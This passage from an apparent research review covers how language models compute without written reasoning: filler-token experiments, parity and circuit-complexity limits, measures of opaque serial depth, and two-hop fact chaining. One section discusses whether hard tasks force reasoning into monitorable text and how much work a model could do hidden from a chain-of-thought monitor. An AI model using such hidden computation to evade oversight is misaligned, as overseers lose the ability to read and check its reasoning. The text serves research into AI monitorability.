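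Attention patterns in DeepSeek V3 gave a first indication that information reaches the answer by way of the filler. Without filler, the answer position directs up to 16% of its attention to the question and most of the rest to the instructions and solved examples. With filler, the question's share at the same layer falls to 3 or 4%, and the filler gets 13 to 18%. The filler positions in turn attend to the question and to each other.

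#### Reading the vectors with the logit lens

To identify this information, Brauer and colleagues used the **logit lens**, which applies the model's output step to vectors from lower layers. That step normally uses the top layer's vector to score every token. If the vector at the third dot in layer 40 gives "74" the highest score of any number, it probably represents 74 in some form. The method misses anything that the network stores in a form unlike its output, and it is unreliable in the early layers.

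In one example, the question about tungsten (atomic number 74) and carbon (atomic number 6) is followed by ten dots. When the model answers correctly, 74 typically appears at the first few dots and 6 at later ones, and their sum, 80, appears in the last layers, just before the answer. When it answers incorrectly, 74 and 6 typically still appear but 80 does not, so the model has retrieved both facts but failed to add them. Without the dots, the two atomic numbers are only weakly visible at the answer position and not clearly separated.

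Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the intermediate results without knowing them in advance. For each question, they applied the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the network, subtracted each token's average score across all questions to remove tokens that appear regardless of the question, and added up the scores over all positions and layers. In 35 to 85% of correctly answered questions, depending on the task and model, the right intermediate results were the top two tokens of the relevant kind (the top two numbers, for example). A second language model, given the 50 highest-scoring tokens but not the question, identified the intermediate results in 82 to 94% of cases.

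The higher figures partly reflect facts the second model learned in training. On two-fact addition in DeepSeek V3, it found both numbers in 82% of cases, but in only 36% after Brauer and colleagues removed all the words from its list. It evidently used the names of elements to decide which numbers were relevant. When random numbers had replaced the original two, it still identified both originals in 39% of cases, presumably because its training covered the periodic table. The equations are better evidence because their nonsense variables offer no such clues. In the equations, the value of the middle variable (79 in the example) was among the top two numbers in 82% of cases, and using the second model did not improve on this.

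#### Transplanting the filler

A number can be readable at a filler position without influencing the answer. Brauer and colleagues tested for influence by transplanting parts of the **KV cache**, which stores the keys and values that each attention layer computes at each position, to avoid recomputing them. A key helps determine how much later positions attend to that position, and a value is the information they copy from it. Later positions get information from earlier ones only through these keys and values, so replacing them at the filler positions replaces all the information the filler can contribute to the answer.

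Suppose one prompt asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93, and another asks the same about Elizabeth I. Mozart died at 35 and Elizabeth at 69, so the answers are 128 and 162. The researchers run both prompts, copy the keys and values at the dots from the Elizabeth prompt into the Mozart prompt, and let the model answer the question about Mozart. If the dots contain nothing that affects the answer, copying them should not make 162 more likely.

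In 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the transplanted answer rose from 96th place to 11th among all the tokens DeepSeek V3 could produce next, and it became the model's answer in 13% of pairs. For systems of equations, the transplanted answer rose from 236th place to 15th and became the model's answer in 6% of pairs. The transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of these pairs, usually to a number that was neither the original answer nor the transplanted one.

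In a more precise version of the test, which used two-fact addition with 50 dots, Brauer and colleagues transplanted only the 12 filler positions where the first atomic number was often readable. This had 93% of the effect of transplanting the whole filler, whereas transplanting the other 41 positions had little effect. So the content readable with the logit lens at these positions influences the answer. But the small number of complete swaps indicates that the filler is only one influence. This is expected, because the question is still in the prompt and the model can often answer without filler.

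### Is it the procedure from the 3SUM experiment?

In the 3SUM procedure, each dot adds its own pair of numbers, independently of the others. Two-fact addition in DeepSeek V3 resembles this a little, because the two atomic numbers appear at different dots. Solving the equations does not resemble it, because each step needs the result of the one before, so the steps can't be computed independently at different dots.

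Brauer and colleagues compared three ways DeepSeek V3 can solve the equations, using 500 examples of each. When the model answered at once, the intermediate results appeared one after another in successive layers at the answer position. When it wrote out its reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it. With 25 filler dots, the results appeared across the dots' positions, in the same layer order as when the model answered at once. Filler thus seems to spread the model's ordinary single-pass calculation over more positions. This comparison relies on visual inspection of averaged heatmaps for one task, so it does not rule out that different dots handle different parts of the calculation.

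The results on equations are also consistent with the principle that filler adds parallel computation but no sequential steps. Filler helped most on this task even though its steps must happen in sequence, but the task needs only a handful of steps, and DeepSeek V3's 61 layers already provide enough serial depth for them. The 4-layer network in the 3SUM experiment had much less spare depth.

One test by Baherwani and colleagues shows that filler can also raise accuracy without any calculation of this kind. They gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems with no solved examples and blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before the filler, so those positions had no access to the numbers to be multiplied. Counting filler raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9% without the block and to 60.7% with it. The filler may have changed how the answer position divides its attention, or moved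 the answer to a position where the model happens to do better.

This means that a gain of a few points is weak evidence of hidden computation, and for most of the models in the 13-model comparison there is no other evidence. It does not explain away the results for DeepSeek V3, where changing the content of the filler changed the answers. A simple shift in position also does not explain the gains in Opus 4.5, because filler before the question shifts the answer just as far and has almost no effect.

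### Attempts to train the ability

So far, it has not been easy to strengthen large models' use of filler with training aimed at it, though it should be if they acquire that use without special training. Baherwani and colleagues tried two methods on Qwen3-235B, which gained from filler only in some settings. First, they fine-tuned it on filler sequences and answers produced by Opus 4.5. The model learned to reproduce the sequences and became better at arithmetic, but it did equally well without the filler. They point out that this is to be expected, because whatever makes the filler useful to Opus 4.5 happens in its internal states and does not appear in the text "1 2 3".

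They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The model could choose its own filler, and on multiplication it settled on colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet (alpha, bravo, charlie) after about 30 training steps. Training raised its accuracy on multiplication without solved examples from 42% to 66.5%. But in a final test on 10,000 problems, the model scored 73.6% with random-number filler and 73.2% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

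In *The Temporal Residual* (November 2026), Cai, Zhu and Arora reported another training failure and a modification that fixed it. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B (4.2 billion parameters) on worked solutions in which filler replaced between 25 and 90% of the reasoning. With 1,024 filler tokens, the standard model scored about two points lower on six benchmarks than when it answered immediately.

Cai and colleagues gave another copy of the model an extra vector that passes from each token to the next, so that each filler token adds a step to the sequence of computation. After the same training, this copy gained ten points on the six benchmarks, and its score on GSM8K rose from 21% to 40%. The gain disappeared when the researchers set the extra vector to zero at the filler positions. They trained the modified model only once, but the contrast fits the theory, because written solutions mostly consist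 of steps that depend on each other, and filler can replace such steps only if it adds serial depth.

### How the predictions from 3SUM fared

Pfau and colleagues were right that the architecture does not prevent large models from using filler. Their guess that the models of early 2024 were unlikely to benefit was less accurate, since Claude 3 Opus, released the month before their paper, performs better when a question is repeated.

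Pfau and colleagues' prediction about training is harder to evaluate. They expected that large models, like the small networks, would need examples whose written steps do not depend on each other in order to learn to use filler. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 learned to use it without training designed for it, so the need for a special curriculum did not carry over to pretraining on a very large body of text. Pfau and colleagues had allowed for this possibility if ordinary text happens to contain enough suitable examples. Nobody has shown that it does, and the condition is so loose that almost any outcome would fit it.

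The failures in the small networks, by contrast, recurred in large models. Neither a 34-million-parameter network nor Qwen3-235B learned anything from examples with dots and a final answer. Small networks almost always failed to use dots after training on reasoning whose steps depend on each other, and Qwen3.5-4B failed after training on similar material. Neither Baherwani and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues tried the one kind of training data that worked for 3SUM, a mixture of filler examples and written steps that can run in parallel. Pfau and colleagues' prediction that existing models would benefit from such training is therefore still open.

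Pfau and colleagues' least accurate prediction was that integer addition would be too simple for filler to help a large model. DeepSeek V3's largest gains came on systems of equations (30 points) and on adding a number to a recalled fact (18 points), and GPT-6 Astra gained over three times as much on competition mathematics as on science questions. Greenblatt's problems also involve a lot of arithmetic, and the results do not show whether filler helps with any other part of them. Filler does help with more than arithmetic, since DeepSeek V3 gained nine points on the letter task, whose final step involves none.

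The prediction was based on the idea that filler helps when a problem is too big for a single pass. But large models also fail at problems well within their capacity. DeepSeek V3 solves 31% of the equations with no filler, so it has a method that works some of the time. Extra positions could make that method more reliable by letting the model retrieve the same number more than once, or by separating values that would otherwise share a single vector. The second explanation fits the logit-lens readings for tungsten and carbon, whose atomic numbers are clearly separated only when there are dots to hold them.

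## Does the theory built on parity show when large models need to write out their reasoning?

Filler lets a model do more work in parallel, but only written text lets it feed a result from the top layer back into the bottom one. Some problems should therefore be out of reach for a model that has to answer immediately. Much of the theory about which problems these are grew out of work on parity. It explains well why transformers learn some problems far more easily with written steps, but it is much less informative about which problems a particular large model cannot solve without them. Researchers have to determine that by measurement.

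### Parity with and without running results

The single-step way to find the parity of the string 1011 is to count the ones, get three, and answer "odd", which is usually coded as 1. The other way is to read from the left and keep track of the parity so far. The first bit is 1, so the running result is 1. The second bit is 0, so the result stays at 1. The third bit flips it to 0, and the fourth flips it back to 1. The running results are 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last is the answer.

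Changing any one bit of 1011 gives 0011, 1111, 1001 or 1010. Each of these has two or four ones, so the parity changes from odd to even every time. A task's sensitivity at a string is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of a given length. For parity, the average sensitivity equals the length, which is the highest possible value. Majority, the task of deciding whether more than half of the bits are ones, is much less sensitive, because a single bit matters only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal. On strings of 101 bits, the average sensitivity is about 8 for majority and 101 for parity.

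A model that answers in a single step must compute a result that is sensitive to every bit in the string. If it writes down the running results instead, each step is easy because it depends only on the current bit and the previous result.

### Transformers can compute parity

In 2020, Michael Hahn proved that two simplified kinds of transformer cannot compute parity for strings of every length. In the first, each attention head copies from exactly one position. The second uses ordinary attention, which takes a weighted average over positions. Parity is hard for the second kind because each bit has only a small share in the average. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, restate the bound: without layer normalisation (a step that rescales each vector to a standard size), flipping one of n bits changes the output at any other position by an amount that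 shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Transformers can compute parity, contrary to a common misreading of the theory. In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak designed by hand a two-layer transformer that computes it for strings of every length, using layer normalisation to magnify small differences. Their design is unrealistic in that it numbers each position as a fraction of the string's total length. A language model reads from left to right, so the total length is not yet available at most positions.

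Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, removed this and several other unrealistic assumptions with a four-layer design that uses ordinary attention, reads from left to right and needs no layer normalisation. They also proved that one layer is never enough to compute parity, so the minimum is two. In a one-layer transformer, each bit contributes separately to a few weighted sums, which the network then puts through a fixed set of comparisons. As with majority, flipping one bit changes the result only for strings close to a tie. The network's average sensitivity can therefore grow only slightly faster than the square root of the string's length, while parity's grows in proportion to the length.

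Parity also lies inside TC0, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits with majority gates can solve. London and Kanade's training hints for pause tokens amount to such a circuit, in which one layer of gates computes the hints and a second combines them. Because a longer string needs more gates but no more layers, parity is a poor example of a problem that needs more sequential steps than a single forward pass allows.

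### Why training rarely finds the solution

If an attention layer simply averages the bits, 1011 gives 0.75. For a string of 100 bits, an average of 0.50 means even parity, 0.51 means odd, and 0.52 means even again. The rest of the network has to switch its answer at every step of 0.01 from 0 to 1. With 10,000 bits, each step is only 0.0001. A network that magnifies such small differences also magnifies small errors in its weights.

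Hahn and Rofin proved two theorems that make this precise. The first says that a transformer needs either large weights or a lot of magnification to compute a sensitive function. Let s be the function's average sensitivity on strings of length n, let B be the factor by which layer normalisation magnifies differences, let C be a quantity that grows with the size of the weights, and let H be the number of attention heads in a layer. Then

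C × (average of B²) ≥ s / √(n log n) − H/n.

For parity, s equals n, so the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n, and the weights or the magnification have to keep growing as the string gets longer. The right-hand side doesn't grow for majority, because s is only about √n.

The second theorem gives a lower limit on the average squared change in a network's output when all its weights are shifted by a small random amount. The answers are coded as −1 and +1, so a squared change of 1 is what would result if the shift wiped out the answer and left an output of 0. For parity, in a network that is wide relative to its number of layers, the limit approaches 1 as the strings get longer, however small the shift. Training moves the weights in small steps, so it has to reach an extremely small region of weight settings.

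To test the theory, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, the effect of small random shifts grew steadily with the length. For majority and two simpler functions, the effect was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. When they trained networks to write the running parities, the effect was still small at about 300 bits. This fits a third theorem, by which the sensitivity of each written step stays bounded however long the string is.

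Hahn and Rofin also tested whether transformers tend to learn less sensitive functions when more than one function fits the training data. They assigned random answers to all 1,024 strings of 10 bits, trained transformers on at most half of the strings and had them predict the answers for the rest. The resulting functions were less sensitive than the originals, and the transformers trained on the fewest examples produced the least sensitive functions.

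The theorems have limits that matter for language models. They describe what happens as strings grow without bound, but don't give a length at which the difficulty begins. They apply to transformers in which every position has access to the whole string, which is not the case in a language model. They also describe the set of possible weights, but not how training moves through it. Short strings were learnable. At 25 bits, 39 of the training runs succeeded, and in those runs the error fell to zero just as the network became very sensitive to shifts in its weights.

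*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) identifies multiplication and finding the median as two other problems that, like parity, have a shallow solution and high sensitivity. Multiplication allows a rough check of the theory against large models. In Baherwani and colleagues' test with four-digit numbers, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3 Flash were almost always right without writing out any reasoning, so high sensitivity was evidently no obstacle for them at this size, although GLM-4.7 got most of the problems wrong. The theory does not predict at how many digits high sensitivity becomes a serious obstacle.

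### A problem that may be too deep for one pass

The best candidate for a simple problem outside TC0 is keeping track of a sequence of rearrangements. For example, five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and the task is to find their final order after a list of instructions such as "swap the first two cups". Swapping the first two cups and then the second and third gives B C A D E. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives C A B D E. Because the order of the instructions matters, counting them isn't enough to solve the problem, whereas parity can be solved by counting the 1s in any order.

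In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that the five-cup problem is as hard as any in NC1, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. NC1 contains all of TC0. If NC1 is larger than TC0, the five-cup problem lies outside TC0, and no fixed-size transformer that meets the usual assumptions about attention and precision can solve it in a single forward pass for lists of every length. Constant-depth circuits can solve the same problem for up to four cups.

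As far as the published results show, nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ. In June 2026, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) still described proving strong limits on general TC0 circuits as a central open problem. AI systems then settled many other questions in the theory of computing. *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theorists, reports OpenAI's October proofs of the unique games conjecture and of a result on randomised computation with little memory. In November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P ≠ NP. But according to the same blog's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof does not supply a technique for separating traditional complexity classes, such as TC0 and NC1. The limit on the five-cup problem therefore still depends on the assumption that these two classes differ,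 which most theorists accept.

### What written steps add

The cup problem is easy when the model writes out its steps. The model writes the order of the cups after each instruction, so each line depends only on the previous line and one instruction.

Several theorems generalise this. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers allowed to write a polynomial number of steps in the input length can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that T written steps are enough for any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Guhao Feng and colleagues proved in 2023 that a transformer of fixed size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations if it writes out its steps. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer of limited depth that answers these problems directly would have to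 grow faster than any polynomial in the problem's length.

Hahn and Rofin point out that theorems of this kind cannot explain why written steps help with parity, because a transformer can express parity without the steps. The explanation has to come from learning. In 2024, Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki studied a one-layer transformer that must find the parity of a hidden subset of the bits. When the training examples included the correct intermediate parities, the network could learn the task in a single update. Without them, any training method that follows the slope of the error at finite precision needs a very large number of updates. In a setting studied by Kaiyue Wen and colleagues, the number of training examples required grows exponentially without written steps but only polynomially with them.

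Written steps can therefore help for two different reasons. A single pass may be too shallow to solve the problem, and then no amount of training will remove the need for written steps. Or a shallow solution may exist but be hard to find, and then better training may find it. Parity is an example of the second case, since Huang and colleagues gradually removed the written steps and were left with a network that finds parity in one pass. The parity experiments are therefore weak evidence that a large model will always have to write out its reasoning.

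### What a limit for growing inputs means at a given size

The theorems about TC0 concern a network of fixed size and inputs that grow without bound. They can have little bearing on inputs of practical length, as the cup problem shows. Instead of carrying out the instructions one at a time, a network can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one remains. Eight instructions take three rounds, 1,024 take ten, and about a million take twenty. If each round used two layers, a 40-layer transformer could handle a list of a million instructions in a single pass.

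That network would still fail on a long enough list, so the theorem would hold. But the theorem doesn't rule out perfect accuracy on every list anyone is likely to put in a prompt. A trained model could also fail completely on lists of ten, since the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the pairing method.

Some problems seem to have no such shortcut. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning in a Markov decision process, where an agent chooses a series of actions whose results are partly random. An ordinary computer can find the best plan in polynomial time, but under widely believed conjectures, no circuit of logarithmic depth can. A model could run out of layers on such a problem much sooner than on the cup problem. To estimate when, researchers need to know how many sequential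 steps a particular model can perform, which a complexity class does not specify.

### Measuring serial depth in real models

Counting layers gives a first estimate of serial depth, but model designs differ in the operations they put in a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count elementary operations. They treat the whole computation, including all the tokens the model writes, as one circuit, and mark the points where a person could read the intermediate result. In a standard language model, these points are the tokens. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations between one readable point and the next.

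Operations that can happen in parallel count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results, and adding n numbers takes about log₂ n steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes two steps, one to multiply and one to apply a simple function. The second takes four, because it must also add four numbers between those two steps. The output takes three, one to multiply and two to add four numbers, so the total is nine.

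A model's true depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, which is generally infeasible to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models. The bound is 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so it grew only 2.6 times while the number of parameters grew 27 times.

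Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, obtained a bound of 1,954 steps for the same 1-billion-parameter model, less than half the earlier figure. They counted any operation on two 32-bit numbers as one step and combined operations wherever this rule allowed. The number of steps depends heavily on what counts as a step, so comparisons make sense only between models measured in the same way.

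For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a context of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. A model with 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the length of the context adds about 1% to this, and doubling the width of the vectors adds about 5%. Doubling the number of layers doubles it.

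Across open models, Sheffield and colleagues found that depth closely follows the number of layers and has risen slowly, roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token. If developers keep increasing training compute fivefold each year and split it between parameters and data as before, depth will grow by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. None of the open models that reason in text had a depth above 17,000 on their measure. The designs of commercial models are secret, but OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

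A high measured depth doesn't always mean more capacity for reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth for its number of layers because each layer contains two long normalisation procedures, which add about 12,200 steps in total. Each procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can do little, if any, reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues accept this as a flaw in their measure.

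The choice of which points count as readable can matter even more. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that refines a block of text over several passes instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 23,571 if the intermediate versions count as readable and at 608,016 if they do not. A comparable standard Gemma model has a depth of 21,235 by the same method. Which DiffusionGemma figure is right depends on whether people can understand the intermediate versions, and a circuit calculation cannot determine that.

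### When large models gain from writing

If written steps mainly help with long computations, they should help large models on some kinds of question and not others. Zayne Sprague and colleagues tested this in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which combines results from more than 100 papers with their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain of thought helped a great deal with mathematics and logic but much less with other questions. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

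This pattern agrees with the theory, since a calculation has steps that use earlier results, whereas answering a question about a historical date depends mostly on recall. But the pattern does not show whether written steps help with arithmetic because the model has too few layers to do the calculation without them, or because it never learned to use its layers reliably. The models that Sprague and colleagues tested also date from 2024 or earlier, before developers trained models extensively to reason at length.

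The filler experiments help separate the two reasons, because filler adds no serial depth. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on systems of equations from 31% to 61%, so at least 30 of the 69 percentage points that the model lost without it were not due to a lack of depth. GPT-6 Astra's gains from filler on competition problems suggest the same. These models' serial depth allows them to do more than they manage without filler, so their accuracy without written reasoning is a poor guide to the limit that depth sets.

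No-CoT answering can improve quickly even if depth grows slowly. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of competition problems immediately in December 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of nearly the same set in September 2026. At the growth rate Sheffield and colleagues estimate, depth would have risen by less than a fifth over those nine months. The comparison is imperfect because the models come from different companies and nobody outside knows how deep either one is. Sheffield and colleagues consider it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models. Greater depth could explain the improvement, but training could also have taught Astra to use its layers better or to recognise more problems as familiar types.

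*Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) takes a more direct approach by estimating no-CoT time horizons for frontier models. A horizon in human working time is closer than circuit depth to what people want to know, but Sheffield and colleagues point out a difficulty with measuring it. A model that has to answer immediately may fail because it cannot find the answer or because the unusual instruction keeps it from using its full abilities. Fine-tuning it to answer immediately would reduce the second problem, but a lot of fine-tuning might teach it new abilities, and the test would then overestimate the original model. A no-CoT horizon therefore describes a model's performance under one testing method, and it may be lower than what the same network could do with other training.

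### Do hard tasks force a model to reason in text?

Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitoring a model's chain of thought is valuable partly because "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks". If a task needs more sequential steps than one forward pass provides, some of the intermediate work has to appear in the text, where a person or another model can read it.

The conditional part of this argument is sound. It follows from how a standard transformer works, whether or not TC0 and NC1 differ. The argument also supports the advice of both Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Sheffield and colleagues to be careful with designs that pass internal vectors instead of words from one step to the next. A model that did this for 1,000 steps could have 1,000 times the opaque serial depth of a single forward pass, an increase that would take about 35 years at 22% a year.

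A task can be hard for people without requiring a long chain of dependent steps, because it may require rare knowledge or a search through many independent possibilities. Proving that a practical task exceeds a model's depth would require showing that every circuit of reasonable size for it is deeper than the model. Theorists cannot yet prove limits of this kind even for simple mathematical functions and general constant-depth circuits. Sheffield and colleagues expect that many of the harmful tasks that worry them, such as working out and revising a long-term strategy, require a lot of sequential thought. However, they describe this partly as a hope and accept that a model could do some harmful things without much sequential thought.

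Even when a task exceeds the limit, the argument guarantees only that *some* of the work passes through the text. A model with thousands of sequential operations per token can do a lot of work between written words. To inform a reader, the text must also mean what it appears to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that it will, mainly because models first learn to use words by imitating people, but they warn that much more training for correct answers could make this less likely. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave this question out of their proposed measure. If a model's written reasoning gradually becomes garbled during ordinary training, its measured depth stays the same, although a reader learns less from the text.

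A small transformer that fails at parity without running results looks just like one that is too shallow, even though a solution with a few layers exists. The same may be true of a large model that currently has to write out its reasoning on some task. A developer can test whether the model succeeds without writing, but a failure applies only to that model and that method of testing. Astra could immediately answer some problems that Opus 4.5 could not, amounting to about a third of all the competition problems, so a safety case that relies on a model's need to write has to be rechecked for each new model.

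## Can large models chain facts without writing the steps?

Some questions take very few steps but are still hard to answer immediately. For example, to name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. A model that writes out its reasoning can write "86" and then only has to recall the name of element 86. A model that answers immediately has to recall the age and use it to find the element in the same forward pass.

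OpenAI's GPT-4 gets only about a tenth of questions that require two lookups right, even though large models have dozens of layers and two lookups should be well within their serial depth. In 2024, experiments with invented facts suggested that the weakness might be fundamental. But by January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was getting most two-lookup questions right.

### Why the first fact has to come early

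Suppose a 40-layer model recalls Tesla's age at death in layers 10 to 15. From layer 15 onwards, the residual stream contains a representation of 86. If the model stores the names of the elements in layers 20 to 25, those layers can use 86 as an atomic number to retrieve radon. If it stores them in layers 5 to 10, 86 arrives too late, because a forward pass never returns to a lower layer.

Researchers call the intermediate result, here 86, the bridge entity. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, estimated how much the order of the layers could lower accuracy. If models stored facts at random depths, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, so a model that knows both facts should answer about half of two-hop questions correctly. It should do better if it stores some facts more than once. A score far below 50% therefore needs another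 explanation.

A model may fail to chain two facts because of how it represents the bridge, which is the answer to the first lookup. When a model learns that Tesla died at 86, training rewards it for producing the token "86". To then look up the element with that number, the model needs a vector that later layers treat like the 86 in a question about element 86. Nothing guarantees that the vector it uses to produce the token is similar to that one.

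### What small networks had to learn

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts about an invented world, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. The network saw every fact on its own, along with about seven times as many two-hop combinations, none of which involved a reserved 5% of the facts.

After about 14,000 training steps, the network got over 99% of its training examples right but at most 9% of new two-hop questions. It approached 100% on the new questions only after about 50 times as much training, an example of grokking. On questions about the reserved facts, it scored zero even after 2 million steps.

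Wang and colleagues studied how the network answered by swapping internal vectors between examples and checking which swaps changed the answer. The lower layers, up to the fifth, looked up the bridge entity, and the upper layers used it to look up the second fact. A fact that can serve as either hop must therefore be stored twice, once in the lower layers and once in the upper ones.

This also suggests why the network eventually stopped memorising. The 38,000 unreserved facts, at 7.2 combinations per fact, give about 274,000 two-hop examples. A network that memorises everything must store about 312,000 items, while one that chains facts needs only two copies of each single fact, or 76,000 items. Training favours the solution that stores less in the long run, and more combinations per fact make its advantage larger. With 18 combinations per fact, the network reached 96.7% on new questions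 before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio made no difference.

The reserved facts never appeared as a second hop, so training did not require the network to store a copy of them in the upper layers. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* supports this account with a different method, measuring how much knowledge transformers of a given size can hold. Its results suggest that a transformer has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions immediately, but only once if it writes out the steps. The role of grokking is less certain. According to *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), grokking is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to form a two-stage circuit of this kind.

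In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues extended the experiment to three and four hops. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from random weights on facts about 500 invented people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". Each person has 20 relations, so every extra hop multiplies the number of possible questions by 20.

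| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions that were enough | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Accuracy on four-hop questions rose abruptly, from 6% with a million training questions to 100% with two million. The network seems to need this much data mainly because of the number of possible combinations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one possible relation at each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops as well. Teaching the shorter chains first reduced the amount of data needed, but that amount still grew with each hop. Inside the network, each bridge entity appeared in a higher layer than the one before, and the number of layers required grew in proportion to the number of hops.

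These numbers don't predict how much text a large language model needs, because Yao and colleagues drew their questions evenly from all combinations of relations, whereas ordinary text uses a few combinations constantly and most never. Large models might still need much more text for each extra hop than for the one before.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found a cause of failure that is probably specific to small networks. A network trained only on single facts never has to learn that an entity it gives as an answer is the same entity when it appears in a question. They added training examples in which the network repeats the bridge entity, the one that links the two facts, so that it answers "86" when given "86". The network then answered two-hop questions without having trained on any. Language models get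 plenty of practice at copying text, so they should not need these extra examples.

However, the repaired networks partly relied on a shortcut, associating the first entity directly with the final answer instead of taking two steps. They were almost always right in the simplest setting, which had one type of first relation, but their accuracy fell steadily as Lin and colleagues increased the number of types to nine.

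### Large models and invented facts

To test large models without interference from memorised answers, Balesni and colleagues made up 693 chains of two facts. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The names are odd because each had to be a single token. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 30 phrasings of each fact, keeping the two facts of a chain in separate documents. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written reasoning. They tested the models on the two-hop questions for the other 243 chains.

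The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the two-hop questions when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues also found that the two open models gave the correct city no more probability than a random one, so they were not close to the right answer.

Balesni and colleagues then tried to fix the failure in two ways. First, they trained only Llama's lower layers on the first facts and only its higher layers on the second facts, to control the order in which the facts were stored. This barely helped, so the storage order cannot be the whole problem. Second, they rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10 whenever it read a two-hop question. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

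Two changes to the set-up did produce correct answers. In one, both facts of a chain appeared in the same training document. In the other, the model was not fine-tuned, and the prompt contained both facts mixed in with ten irrelevant chains. The same-document result is weaker evidence for reasoning in steps, because a model can associate Russ directly with Showing when both facts are in one document. When facts from ten other chains separated the two facts in the document, accuracy fell to chance, although the model still gave the correct city a higher probability than a random one.

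Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, studied the effect of irrelevant facts in the prompt. The large models they tested tended to guess at random among the candidate answers. A three-layer transformer trained on the task also guessed at first, then suddenly learned to ignore the irrelevant facts and reached 100% accuracy. Since guessing was a stage of learning in the small network, it may not be a permanent limit in large ones.

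#### One invented fact and one real one

The most important experiment combined an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts linking fictional people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked the model who created this person's favourite language. The model already knew from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala, but it could not have seen Odersky linked to a fictional person.

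Across 17 sets of facts, the model recalled over 99% of the invented ones and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. That 20% is modest but well above chance, and neither memorised answers nor lucky associations can explain it.

This experiment was not in the first version of the paper, from November 2024. That version concluded that large language models "lack a general capability for latent multihop reasoning", based on the failures with invented facts and a test of nine commercial and open models on real facts. It suggested that the limitation was fundamental and might make AI agents easier to oversee. The final version, published in 2025 as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, concludes nearly the opposite, that the models are "undeniably capable" of such reasoning. It also warns other researchers that an apparent limitation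 may come from an artificial set-up.

#### Why does one real fact make a difference?

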